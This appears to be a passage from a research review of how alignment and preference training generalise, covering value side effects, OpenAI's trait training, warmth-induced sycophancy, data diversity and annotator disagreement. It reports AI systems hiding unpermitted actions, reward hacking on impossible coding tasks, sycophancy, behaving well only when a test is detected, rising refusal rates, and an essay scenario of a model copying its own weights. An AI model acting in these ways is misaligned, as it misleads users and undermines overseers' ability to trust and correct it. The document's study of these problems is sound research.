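Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience rather than measurement, and it covers alignment training in general, not just preference data. It deserves weight because Anthropic has worked hard to make character training generalise and would want it to succeed.

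It is also consistent with the near-zero rates on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues cautioned that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and can't rule out harmful autonomous action in others. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

Lindsey's team now studies how training generalises and how to monitor a model's internal activity, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to check whether an agent has adopted the principles its training was supposed to teach, because an agent that learned only to avoid certain scenarios would behave the same way in those scenarios.

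## Whether training on one value changes others

The experiments on agents changed the setting between training and test but kept the value much the same. Training a model on one value may also change others that it was not trained on. For example, a model trained to be honest may become less kind, or more willing to admit mistakes. One reason is that the two responses in a preference pair rarely differ in only one value, just as they rarely differ in quality without also differing in surface cues such as length. A model may also link two values because they tend to occur together in its pretraining text.

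### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues measured such effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They kept only principles that a judge could recognise in a single reply and whose opposite a model could plausibly write. The second condition ruled out the gravest principles, because models refuse to write examples of things like helping with a biological weapon. The remaining values are fairly specific habits, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or answering without unsolicited moralising.

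The training pairs came from six public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and Anthropic's early assistant data, but Qwen-3.6-27B relabeled them by judging which response in each pair better followed each value. A pair counted as relevant to a value if the judge's probabilities for the two responses differed by at least 0.5. Each pair was then assigned to only one value, which gave 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. The datasets had too few suitable pairs for the other 17, so the preference experiments test those values but don't train on them. The study therefore doesn't test human labels, and because one model applied a written definition throughout, it also doesn't involve averaging over annotators who disagree.

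The researchers used four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They first trained each one with SFT on about 20,000 examples unrelated to any of the values, then trained a separate copy on each value with DPO. In a parallel set of runs, they used SFT on 5,000 synthetic conversations per value instead of DPO on preference pairs.

Each of the 11,188 scenarios in the full test forces a choice between two values. In one, a gardener with no time for research wants a single definitive answer on whether to prune roses before the first frost. One of the two options is to confidently recommend light pruning and say there is no need to ask a local expert. A language-model judge rated how well each reply followed a value. The model's adherence to a value is its average rating over all scenarios involving that value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

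The generalisation score compares a model's adherence to value $v_2$ before training, $a$, with its adherence after training on value $v_1$, $a'$:

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

The first line is the rescaled transfer gain, which expresses a gain as a share of the room left for improvement. The second expresses a loss as a share of the starting adherence. If adherence rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the score is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.3 divided by 0.6, or −0.5. Losses need their own denominator because a model that starts near 1 has almost no room left for improvement, and dividing a large fall by that small number gives extreme results. An older formula did this and produced one score of −6.20.

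Training on a value closed between 26% and 42% of the remaining gap for that value, depending on the model and the method. It also changed other values, though by less. For Qwen-3-8B after DPO, the average score on the trained value was 0.33, and the average size of the effect on an untrained value, in either direction, was 0.18, more than half as large. The worst side effect was −0.79, meaning that training on one value removed nearly four fifths of the model's adherence to another.

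Some of the change in other values is built into the test. When a scenario sets two values against each other, a model that follows one more closely will usually follow the other less. The scores show how training reorders a model's priorities, so a low score doesn't mean that the model would abandon the value when nothing competes with it.

The training data may also contribute. Many pairs were probably relevant to several values, though Liu and colleagues assigned each to just one. If the more honest reply is usually also the less padded one, training on honesty teaches brevity directly, without the model having to generalise.

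Liu and colleagues compared side effects between models using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tables of scores put the effects in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Different models trained with the same method on the same data had very similar side effects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. The correlations between DPO and SFT, which used different data, were only 0.58 to 0.69, even within a single base model. Liu and colleagues take the overall agreement as evidence that language models organise values in much the same way. That may be right, but models trained on identical pairs could also agree because they learned the same unintended lessons from those pairs.

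### Predicting side effects before training

Nobody can train and test a model for every combination of values, so a way to predict side effects would be useful. Liu and colleagues tried to predict them from the similarity between two values' definitions, which they measured by converting each definition into a vector with a standard text-embedding model. The predictions barely correlated with the measured effects (a correlation of 0.05).

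They then compared the model's internal activations when it acts on each value. In one method, they prompted the base model to write replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a persona vector, is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to the value. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45.

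Definitions probably do so badly because their wording shows what a value is about but not which direction it shifts behaviour. One of the 66 values is answering well-established questions confidently, without unnecessary hedging, and another is acknowledging uncertainty. Their definitions share a subject, but a model that learns to hedge less will tend to move towards the first value and away from the second. Activations come from actual replies, so they can reflect something like hedging, and DPO also trains on the contrast between replies.

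Another comparison supports this explanation. Predictions improved substantially when the same text-embedding model was applied to the sample replies instead of the definitions, though the best predictions from activations were still better. Much of the advantage of activations over definitions therefore comes from using information about behaviour, and only part of it from looking inside the network.

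A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, corresponding to about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects. It can help researchers choose which side effects to test for first, but it can't replace the tests.

Predictions based on similarity could not have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer need not be. For example, training on honesty might make a model more willing to disagree with experts without the reverse holding to the same degree. To find the ceiling, Liu and colleagues made each table of scores symmetrical and correlated it with the original, which gave 0.89 on average. Asymmetry therefore explains little of the shortfall. The particular content of the training pairs might explain more, but computing the persona vectors from those pairs did not improve the predictions significantly. Noise in the measured scores may also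 contribute, and the ceiling does not account for it.

Liu and colleagues also used the vectors to group 266 values found in real conversations with Claude into four clusters: healthy relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. These clusters matched the measured training effects better than two existing classifications did, one based on descriptions of values and the other on theories of human values.

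### Sets of values that fit together

Developers train models on many values at once, and some combinations may hold up better than others. Liu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of values as the average similarity between their persona vectors. They chose 64 sets of six values to cover a wide range of coherence and trained a copy of Qwen-3-8B on each set with DPO, using 2,000 pairs per value.

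To test robustness, the researchers took scenarios where a value from the set conflicted with one from outside it, and inserted a reply that violated the set's value as though the model had written it. The user then says "Tell me more", and a robust model returns to its trained values instead of continuing to violate them. Robustness, adjusted for how well each model followed its values initially, had a correlation of 0.43 with coherence measured from the persona vectors. When the researchers measured coherence from the definitions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.37). Two other measures of robustness correlated more strongly with coherence measured from the persona vectors, at 0.58 and 0.62.

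Compatible values may reinforce one another, as Liu and colleagues suppose, or the coherent models may have been trained on more examples of each behaviour. Six similar values amount to 12,000 examples of nearly the same behaviour, while six unrelated ones get 2,000 examples each. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also involved only one small model and random sets of values, which no developer would choose. In practice, dropping values to gain coherence would often be a mistake, since people want a model to be both candid and considerate even if training on one weakens the other. The measure looks more useful for finding which values in a set need extra data.

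### Training on fifteen traits together

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied transfer by training on fifteen good traits at once and testing far from the training data. The traits include truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote conversations that put each trait under pressure in twelve domains, from medicine and law to creative writing.

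Every conversation has its own written criteria for a good reply. In an example from Jagadeesh and colleagues, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the model cited earlier. Under the criteria, a good reply must clearly retract the citation, include no invented citations, and summarize the evidence in a way the user could defend.

The rewards in reinforcement learning came from these criteria rather than from human preference pairs, so the study shows how far good behaviour can spread when its rewards are well specified.

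The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The baseline used OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement-learning data, and the second model used that mix with 5% replaced by trait conversations. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. The second model also did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better than the baseline on 30 tests and worse on three.

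Two controls test whether the model improved only because its training data covered the same subjects as the tests. In the first, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and none of the 19 tests was about health. The model beat its baseline on 17 of them, 14 significantly, and was significantly worse on one. The largest reported gain was on programming tasks with no honest solution, where its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a test of general misalignment, its score rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance (p = 0.27), although the paper's abstract lists general misalignment among the improvements.

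The second control left out all health and science conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that scores on health and mental-health tests still rose about as much as with the full data, but don't state whether these gains were significant.

A third comparison shows that the rewards mattered more than the conversations. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the full trait model improved significantly on seven. A developer who collected varied, difficult prompts but scored the replies for ordinary helpfulness might therefore gain very little.

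### Refusals and shared features

Part of the trait model's improvement came from refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. To separate out this effect, Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the models only on cases where neither refused. A selection of their results shows how much the remaining difference depends on the test.

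| Test | Baseline refusals | Trait model refusals | Change in score where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |
| Everyday chat | 1.5% | 2.7% | – |

Refusals clearly don't explain the gain on impossible coding tasks. They may explain most of the gain on scheming and deceptive reasoning, where the models scored almost the same when both gave an answer. Over 20 tests, the average gain was 0.11 with refusals excluded, which the paper cites as evidence that refusals aren't the main cause. But seven of those tests measured the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06.

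The tests may also overlap with the training data more than their subjects suggest. One of the fifteen traits is to pursue the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make a task legitimate, which is close to a definition of avoiding reward hacking. The description of corrigibility includes accepting shutdown and not guarding one's own goals, which tests of scheming also measure. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a truthfulness exercise, a coding test and a deception test might all depend on one tendency towards honesty. They treat this as part of their hypothesis that alignment may consist of a few broad tendencies, so that training on those improves many things at once.

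Their survey of existing models gives the hypothesis only weak support. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average correlation between two tests was 0.11. That is above chance, but a model's result on one test is still a poor guide to its result on another. The largest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% when the researchers shuffled the scores.

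The health-only control doesn't show whether training on one value changes others, because health conversations can reward the same honesty that a coding test requires. As with the advice data in *Teaching Claude Why*, the setting differs between training and test but the value is the same. None of the controls left a trait out of training and then tested for it. The study is therefore strong evidence that a value learned in one domain can carry over to other domains, but much weaker evidence that training on one value instils another.

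The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well only during them. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at the 16 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait model did better on 14 of them, so recognising artificial tests can't fully explain the gains. However, the average gain on these 16 tests, which are the closest to what users would experience, was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points across all 53 tests.

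The training also made good behaviour harder to undo by prompting. When a prompt steered the models towards bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt for careful advice helped both about equally, so the trait model hadn't stopped responding to instructions in general.

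### When a good trait makes a model less reliable

Many developers want their models to be warm, but training for warmth can reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies with SFT, then tested them on factual and medical questions.

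On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". Agreeing with users' mistakes is called sycophancy.

The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

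To rule out fine-tuning itself as the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the harm seems to come from warmth, though they caution that the two styles may differ in other ways. They suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that models learned this association from human text.

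A related test supports that explanation. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that two of the original models also made more errors when they were only instructed to be warm. The increase was less consistent, but it reached up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Because this test involved no fine-tuning, at least part of the link between warmth and error must already have existed in the models.

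In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used preference data to look for side effects of training on one value. They drew pairs for fifteen values from four public datasets, all of which Liu and colleagues also used, and trained eight models with DPO. They kept only pairs in which one response expressed the value and the other did not, and they always labelled the response expressing it as preferred, which often reversed the original label. In 53% of the 66,509 empathy pairs, the empathetic response had originally been rejected, so these datasets do not consistently favour empathy.

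Models trained on one value also expressed related values, such as innovation after training on creativity and fairness after training on justice. They refused harmful requests more often after training on empathy, honesty or respect for the law, even though many of the training pairs didn't come from safety datasets. Training on creativity reduced refusals more than training on violence or deception did. Training on any of the fifteen values made the models more validating and more likely to use empathetic language.

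The evidence that this last result holds for preference training in general is weaker than it looks. The tests of refusals and empathetic language combined DPO with a system prompt telling the model to express the value. In models that had already been through SFT or further post-training, DPO alone raised the share of replies expressing the intended value from about 3% to about 4%, while the prompt alone raised it to between 16% and 54%. So in those models the prompt probably caused most of the side effects too. Arora and colleagues also compared their trained models only with the originals, not with copies trained on randomly chosen pairs, so some of the rise in validation may come from the datasets as a whole rather than from any particular value.

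OpenAI's trait model didn't show the decline that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training. Its sycophancy score and its results on medical questions both improved. A plausible reason is that truthfulness was one of its fifteen traits and warmth was not, so a comforting but false reply would have failed the criteria in many conversations. The warmth data included nothing to discourage false replies, since the rewriting changed only the style of each reply. The two studies also differ in their models and training methods, and nobody has yet trained the same model for warmth with and without rewards for accuracy.

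## What diversity in preference data adds

Developers who can't rely on transfer can collect more varied preference data, so that fewer situations are new to the model. They can vary the prompts, the responses, or the annotators who choose between responses. Researchers measure variety in prompts by counting distinct phrases or by having a language model sort the prompts into task categories. They measure variety in responses by counting the responses to each prompt or comparing their quality scores. For annotators, they report countries, languages and professions, and how often the annotators agree.

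Under a fixed budget, more of one kind of variety usually means less of another. A developer who can afford to label 48,000 responses could cover 24,000 prompts with two responses each, or 12,000 prompts with four each.

### More prompts or more responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They took Anthropic's early assistant data, which has two responses per prompt, and added two more from older models. They trained OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B with a method that learns from the whole ranking of responses. The table shows the average score a reward model gave the trained models' answers.

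| Prompts | Responses per prompt | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 53.78 | 55.16 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 54.67 | 55.89 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 55.30 | 57.50 |

Four responses per prompt also did best when the budget was an eighth as large. Song and colleagues conclude that a few prompts are enough to bring out aligned behaviour, and that extra responses give a clearer signal of what people prefer.

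Much of this gain may come from quality rather than variety, because the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two. When Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with SFT on the top-ranked response alone, it still gained 1.5 points from the switch to fewer prompts with four responses each. A reward model, rather than people, ranked all the responses, and another from the same project scored the trained models, though comparisons by GPT-4 showed the same trend.

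Song and colleagues also proposed a measure of prompt diversity:

$$d = u\, m^{p}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, $u$ is the share of their two-token sequences that are distinct, and $p$, set to 0.5, makes each additional prompt count for less. The measure predicted reward well across 24 training sets. But those sets ranged from 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, so the fit may mostly reflect diminishing returns from more data.

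A more direct test kept the number of prompts at 12,000 and chose half of them for having little wording in common with the rest. This raised $d$ from 18.86 to 19.75. Across six training set-ups, the reward rose by about a quarter of a point on average, though it fell in one. All the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the study doesn't show whether variety helps in an unseen domain.

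### Quality and contrast within a pair

In controlled DPO experiments, He and colleagues had a language model score each response from 0 to 9, which allows a comparison of response variety and quality.

The quality of the preferred response had the largest effect. Pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 led to results 9.35 points better than pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less, after controlling for the score gap between the two responses. Pairs with a gap of two or three points led to results 5.42 points better than pairs with larger gaps and 1.29 points better than pairs with a one-point gap.

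Pairing the model's own responses with responses from other models helped less. It beat using only other models' responses by 1.38 points and using only the model's own by 2.56. Multi-turn conversations barely helped, improving only the scores on one benchmark's follow-up questions.

He and colleagues also compared prompts by how much the scores of five models' responses varied. Prompts that produced similar scores worked best, so more variety in quality was harmful here. The researchers suggest that these prompts teach finer distinctions, whereas widely varying scores often reflect obvious errors.

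In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the even mix of sources but tied each source to a label. When the preferred response always came from the model itself and the rejected one always came from another model, the average on three benchmarks fell from 29.39 to 23.37. With the roles reversed, it fell to 15.88, slightly below the model's score before any preference training. They think the model learned superficial signs of which model wrote a response instead of what made it good.

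The six benchmarks cover chat, instruction-following, mathematics, coding and reasoning. The study withheld no domain from training, so its results measure performance on standard benchmarks, not transfer to new domains.

### Mixing tasks

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets using the same training settings. Four mix many tasks, and the largest of these, TuluDPO, has roughly 270,000 pairs. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming, so its results on other subjects test transfer to unseen domains. The table shows scores for two models before preference training ("start") and after DPO on either TuluDPO or Code-Preference-Pairs.

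| Benchmark | Llama, start | Llama, code pairs | Llama, TuluDPO | Qwen, start | Qwen, code pairs | Qwen, TuluDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.93 | 70.68 | 67.24 | 72.66 | 84.54 | 80.49 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.19 | 76.35 | 79.48 | 71.27 | 72.24 | 76.84 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.45 | 69.90 | 80.35 | 68.06 | 71.05 | 78.04 |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 54.95 | 45.05 | 57.93 | 59.22 | 59.56 | 60.32 |
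| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 46.84 | 56.15 | 56.78 | 51.64 | 52.10 | 54.46 |
| Average of all 14 benchmarks | 50.09 | 50.16 | 53.96 | 56.55 | 58.11 | 59.56 |

Training on code pairs improved results on code, but across the 12 benchmarks that don't involve programming, Qwen's average score hardly changed and Llama's fell by 1.6 points. TuluDPO raised the same averages by 2.4 points for Qwen and 3.5 for Llama. A mixed dataset like TuluDPO is clearly the better choice for a general assistant. But TuluDPO contains mathematics and many requests for information, so its gains on these benchmarks don't show transfer to new tasks. The datasets also differ greatly in size.

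Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts into 12 categories. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of each mixed dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only a few per cent. They also checked the preference labels against the scores of a separate reward model, which matched the labels for only 70% to 80% of the pairs in the mixed datasets. Some of the differences between datasets may therefore come from the quality of their labels.

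They then built their own mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. A first version of 170,000 pairs kept only well-written prompts and pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model. With Llama, it beat TuluDPO by just 0.2 points and did worse on programming and instruction-following. Filtering for quality had removed many reasoning tasks and requests for information. Adding 17,000 pairs about mathematics and code raised the average from 54.16 to 55.36, and another 3,000 pairs, mostly requests for information, raised it to 56.04.

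The last step added little data but improved nearly every benchmark, including those for mathematics and code. The final mixture was also better than TuluDPO on all eight models tested, although it was 30% smaller. However, the researchers chose the additions after seeing where the first version had scored badly. UltraMix therefore shows that a developer can improve a dataset for known tests by filling its gaps, but this method would not correct weaknesses in domains that nobody thought to test.

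### HelpSteer3-Preference

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) also aims for variety, but with human labels. It has more than 40,000 comparisons in four parts: general requests, science and engineering (STEM), code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 languages other than English. The responses came from 17 models. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and annotators for the multilingual part had to be fluent in the language.

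Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B on different parts of the data and tested them on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, where the task is to identify the correct answer to difficult questions.

| Training data | Comparisons in the dataset | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
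| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| All four | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Combining the three English parts gave better results than any one of them alone. This supports mixing tasks, although the combined set was also larger. Adding the multilingual part lowered both scores. Yet the multilingual part alone, with a fifth of the data, gave the best result on RM-Bench, even though RM-Bench has no multilingual section.

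Length explains much of this. In RM-Bench cases where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted than the better one, the multilingual reward model was right 80.0% of the time and the English one 71.1%. When length and formatting favoured the better response, the English model did better, by 92.1% to 86.5%. Training on multilingual data seems to have made the reward model rely less on length, though the right English data might have the same effect.

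The trained policies ranked in the opposite order. Reinforcement learning with the English reward model raised Llama-3.3-70B from 62.4 to 87.0 on the chat benchmark Arena Hard, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Each policy also trained on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual policy trained mostly on prompts in other languages but was tested in English. The result is weak evidence of how much the multilingual data would help users who write in Korean or Polish, for whom Wang and colleagues most wanted to broaden the data.

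The code part did not help even on coding. A reward model trained only on it scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, lower than the models trained on any other part. The annotators had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark tests only correctness.

Generative reward models did better with the mixture, so whether variety helps depends partly on the model being trained. One generative model scored 75.1% on JudgeBench when trained on all four parts, more than when trained on either the English or the multilingual data alone. Writing out its reasoning about each case may help a model apply different standards to different requests.

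### What the theory says about coverage

Two mathematical analyses help explain why variety can both help and hurt. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, follow each pair's reward margin, the preferred response's lead in implicit reward, during training. For a new example $\tilde x$ with margin $\tilde r$, they show that

$$\frac{d\tilde r}{dt} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\,\big(\tilde y_w-\tilde y_l\big)^{\!\top}\big(y_{w,i}-y_{l,i}\big)\; g(\tilde x)^{\!\top} g(x_i)$$

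where $g(x)$ is the model's internal representation of a prompt, $r_i$ is the margin of training pair $i$, and each $y$ is a one-token answer written as a vector. A training pair helps with the new example if the two prompts have similar representations and the same answer is preferred in both. If the representations are similar but the preferred answers are opposite, the pair does harm. If the representations have nothing in common, it has no effect.

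To get a guarantee, Im and Li assume that the data cover $K$ values, each with its own direction in the model's representations, at right angles to all the others. There are $Q$ examples that agree with each value and $Q$ that oppose it. Under some further conditions, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

The bound grows in proportion to the number of values and eventually shrinks as the examples per value increase. With a fixed total of $N = 2KQ$ pairs, more variety has a drawback, because doubling the number of values halves the training examples for each.

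Developers can't use the formula to work out how much data to collect. Even for a single value, the bound rules nothing out until it falls below 1, which takes about 5.6 billion examples per cluster. Im and Li also derive a tighter bound, but the theory is mainly useful for showing the direction of the effects. The paper's later version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025), likewise presents its bound as evidence that learning a wide set of values is hard.

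An experiment with Llama 2 supports the predicted direction. Im and Li trained it on 1 to 16 personas, such as "risk averse", with 1,000 statements each, to say whether it would make statements typical of those personas. With more personas, the reward margins on both training and new statements grew more slowly. All the runs had the same number of training steps, so the result shows that learning takes longer, but not whether it ends at a worse level. The new statements came from the same personas as the training data, so the experiment did not test whether the training carries over to other personas.

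The guarantee leaves out most of what matters for transfer. It covers only one-token answers to new examples from the training distribution, and the analysis of longer responses gives no guarantee. The theory also places the values at right angles, so the model can hardly learn one from another, whereas Liu and colleagues found side effects between values more than half as large as the effect on the trained value. Adding a value may therefore be easier than the theory suggests if it overlaps with the others in helpful ways, or harder if it conflicts with them.

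Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse reinforcement learning instead. They describe each prompt and response by a list of numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Their main condition, called feature coverage, is that

$$\phi(x,y) = V_S\, b_S(x,y) + \rho_S(x,y), \qquad \lVert \rho_S(x,y)\rVert \le \epsilon_n$$

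The matrix $V_S$ captures how responses to the $n$ training prompts differ. The first term is the part of a new response that those differences cover, and $\rho_S$ is the part they miss. The condition requires the missed part to shrink at least as fast as $1/n$ for every possible prompt and response. The bound on the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it.

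The condition assumes the answer to the question of whether alignment transfers. Suppose that every training prompt is a chat request and that some feature records whether a tool call stays within the user's permission. Responses to chat requests never differ in that feature, so $V_S$ can't cover it no matter how many chat prompts are added, though a few agentic prompts might change that. This is a good argument for varying what the prompts require, but not for collecting more prompts of the same kind.

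Li and colleagues also assume that the true rewards are known, so their analysis leaves out the problem of a reward model that scores unfamiliar answers wrongly. They tested the theory only in small simulations. They warn that people's preferences may not fit a weighted sum, and that relying on the bound in safety-critical uses could lead developers to underestimate errors.

### Whose preferences the model learns

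More varied annotators might be expected to give a model more varied views. Standard training works against this, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove. Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer answer B. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between the two rewards is then $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Putting this into the KL-regularised optimum gives

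$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reference model gives both the same probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model's odds of choosing A are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and a lower value would make the model favour A more strongly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model would choose A about 85% of the time even if the reference model had favoured B by ten to one.

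Broader recruitment therefore matters most when it changes which answer has the majority. If new annotators move the split between A and B from 60/40 to 40/60, the model switches almost completely from A to B. If they move it from 90/10 to 70/30, the model still gives the minority's answer only about 0.02% of the time, even though the minority has tripled. Even a perfectly representative group of annotators could produce a model that represents only the majority on each question.

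The result describes the optimum, and real training may stop before reaching it. Exaggerating the majority view can also be useful. When annotators disagree because some made mistakes, the majority is more likely to be right, and a model that copied the full range of labels would copy the mistakes too. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the Anthropic dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be noise.

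The proposed remedy, soft preference learning, splits the KL penalty into two terms. One, with weight $\alpha$, rewards variety in the model's answers, and the other, with weight $\beta$, keeps the answers likely under the reference model. With two answers, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer each answer. When $\alpha$ is 1, the preference factor $p^{1/\alpha}$ matches that share exactly. In practice, quality fell when $\alpha$ was high, and values between ordinary training and full proportionality worked best. A developer who wants minority views to appear in a model's answers therefore has to change the training objective as well as the group of annotators.

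Processing labels can remove disagreement even earlier. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions annotated HelpSteer3-Preference, with three to five of them judging each comparison. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the whole comparison if even those differed too much. Agreement in the resulting dataset is 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This filtering is sensible when a programmer has missed a bug, but it also discards cases in which people from different countries wanted different things.

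The recruitment gave the dataset expertise and languages that a small group of contractors would lack. But the dataset doesn't show what a wider range of values would add, because the annotators for different parts also judged different tasks. The annotators for the multilingual part worked for a different company and gave more cautious ratings, which may reflect their instructions or easier prompts as much as their cultures.

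Changing the annotators may matter little for ordinary helpfulness. People who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as those who had. But both groups were contractors for the same company, doing the same kind of work, so the result may not extend to political or moral questions.

### The argument for broadening alignment training

The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* applies the case for variety to high-stakes decisions, using an example from its author's past work training neural networks to recognise objects. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines may well recognise one with four, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is much further from its training data. The essay argues that training a chatbot and hoping it would run the world well is like expecting the network to recognise the wooden fork.

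It recommends broadening the data in two ways. The first is to include the decisions that people worry about most. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its own weights out of the developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model could influence people so that the world runs in ways nearly everyone would prefer. The second is to vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the context and the length of the conversation, as a vision researcher would vary the lighting. A small proportion of such examples might be enough.

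The essay offers this as one of many partial measures and says that little research has tested it directly. It mentions *Only-IF* (2024), which reportedly found that models could follow instructions with unfamiliar meanings only once the variety of meanings in training passed a threshold. *Only-IF* tested unseen tasks, but for instruction-following rather than preferences or values.

The essay also describes how broadening could backfire. Suppose most of a model's training rewards pursuing power, and a few added examples teach it to conclude that it is a harmless assistant. A model that reasons well about its goals might notice the conflict and reject the added lesson, in which case the examples would give developers only false confidence.

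Readers of the essay raised a different objection. Elaborate scenarios about escaping weights look artificial, so a model trained on many of them may learn to recognise tests and behave well only when it detects one. Some readers thought this had happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It behaved well on tests that resembled its training scenarios and worse elsewhere, which fits the objection. However, a model that had only memorised how to act in a few kinds of scenario, and had learned nothing about being tested, would show the same pattern.

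The objection is strongest against adding many versions of one dramatic scenario, which differ only superficially. It applies less to training that looks like ordinary use, such as Anthropic's safety exercises with added tools. It also can't fully explain the gains of OpenAI's trait model, because those gains also appeared in tests built from real use. Developers who broaden their alignment data should therefore check the results on realistic cases that show few signs of being tests.

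### Narrow data that transferred well

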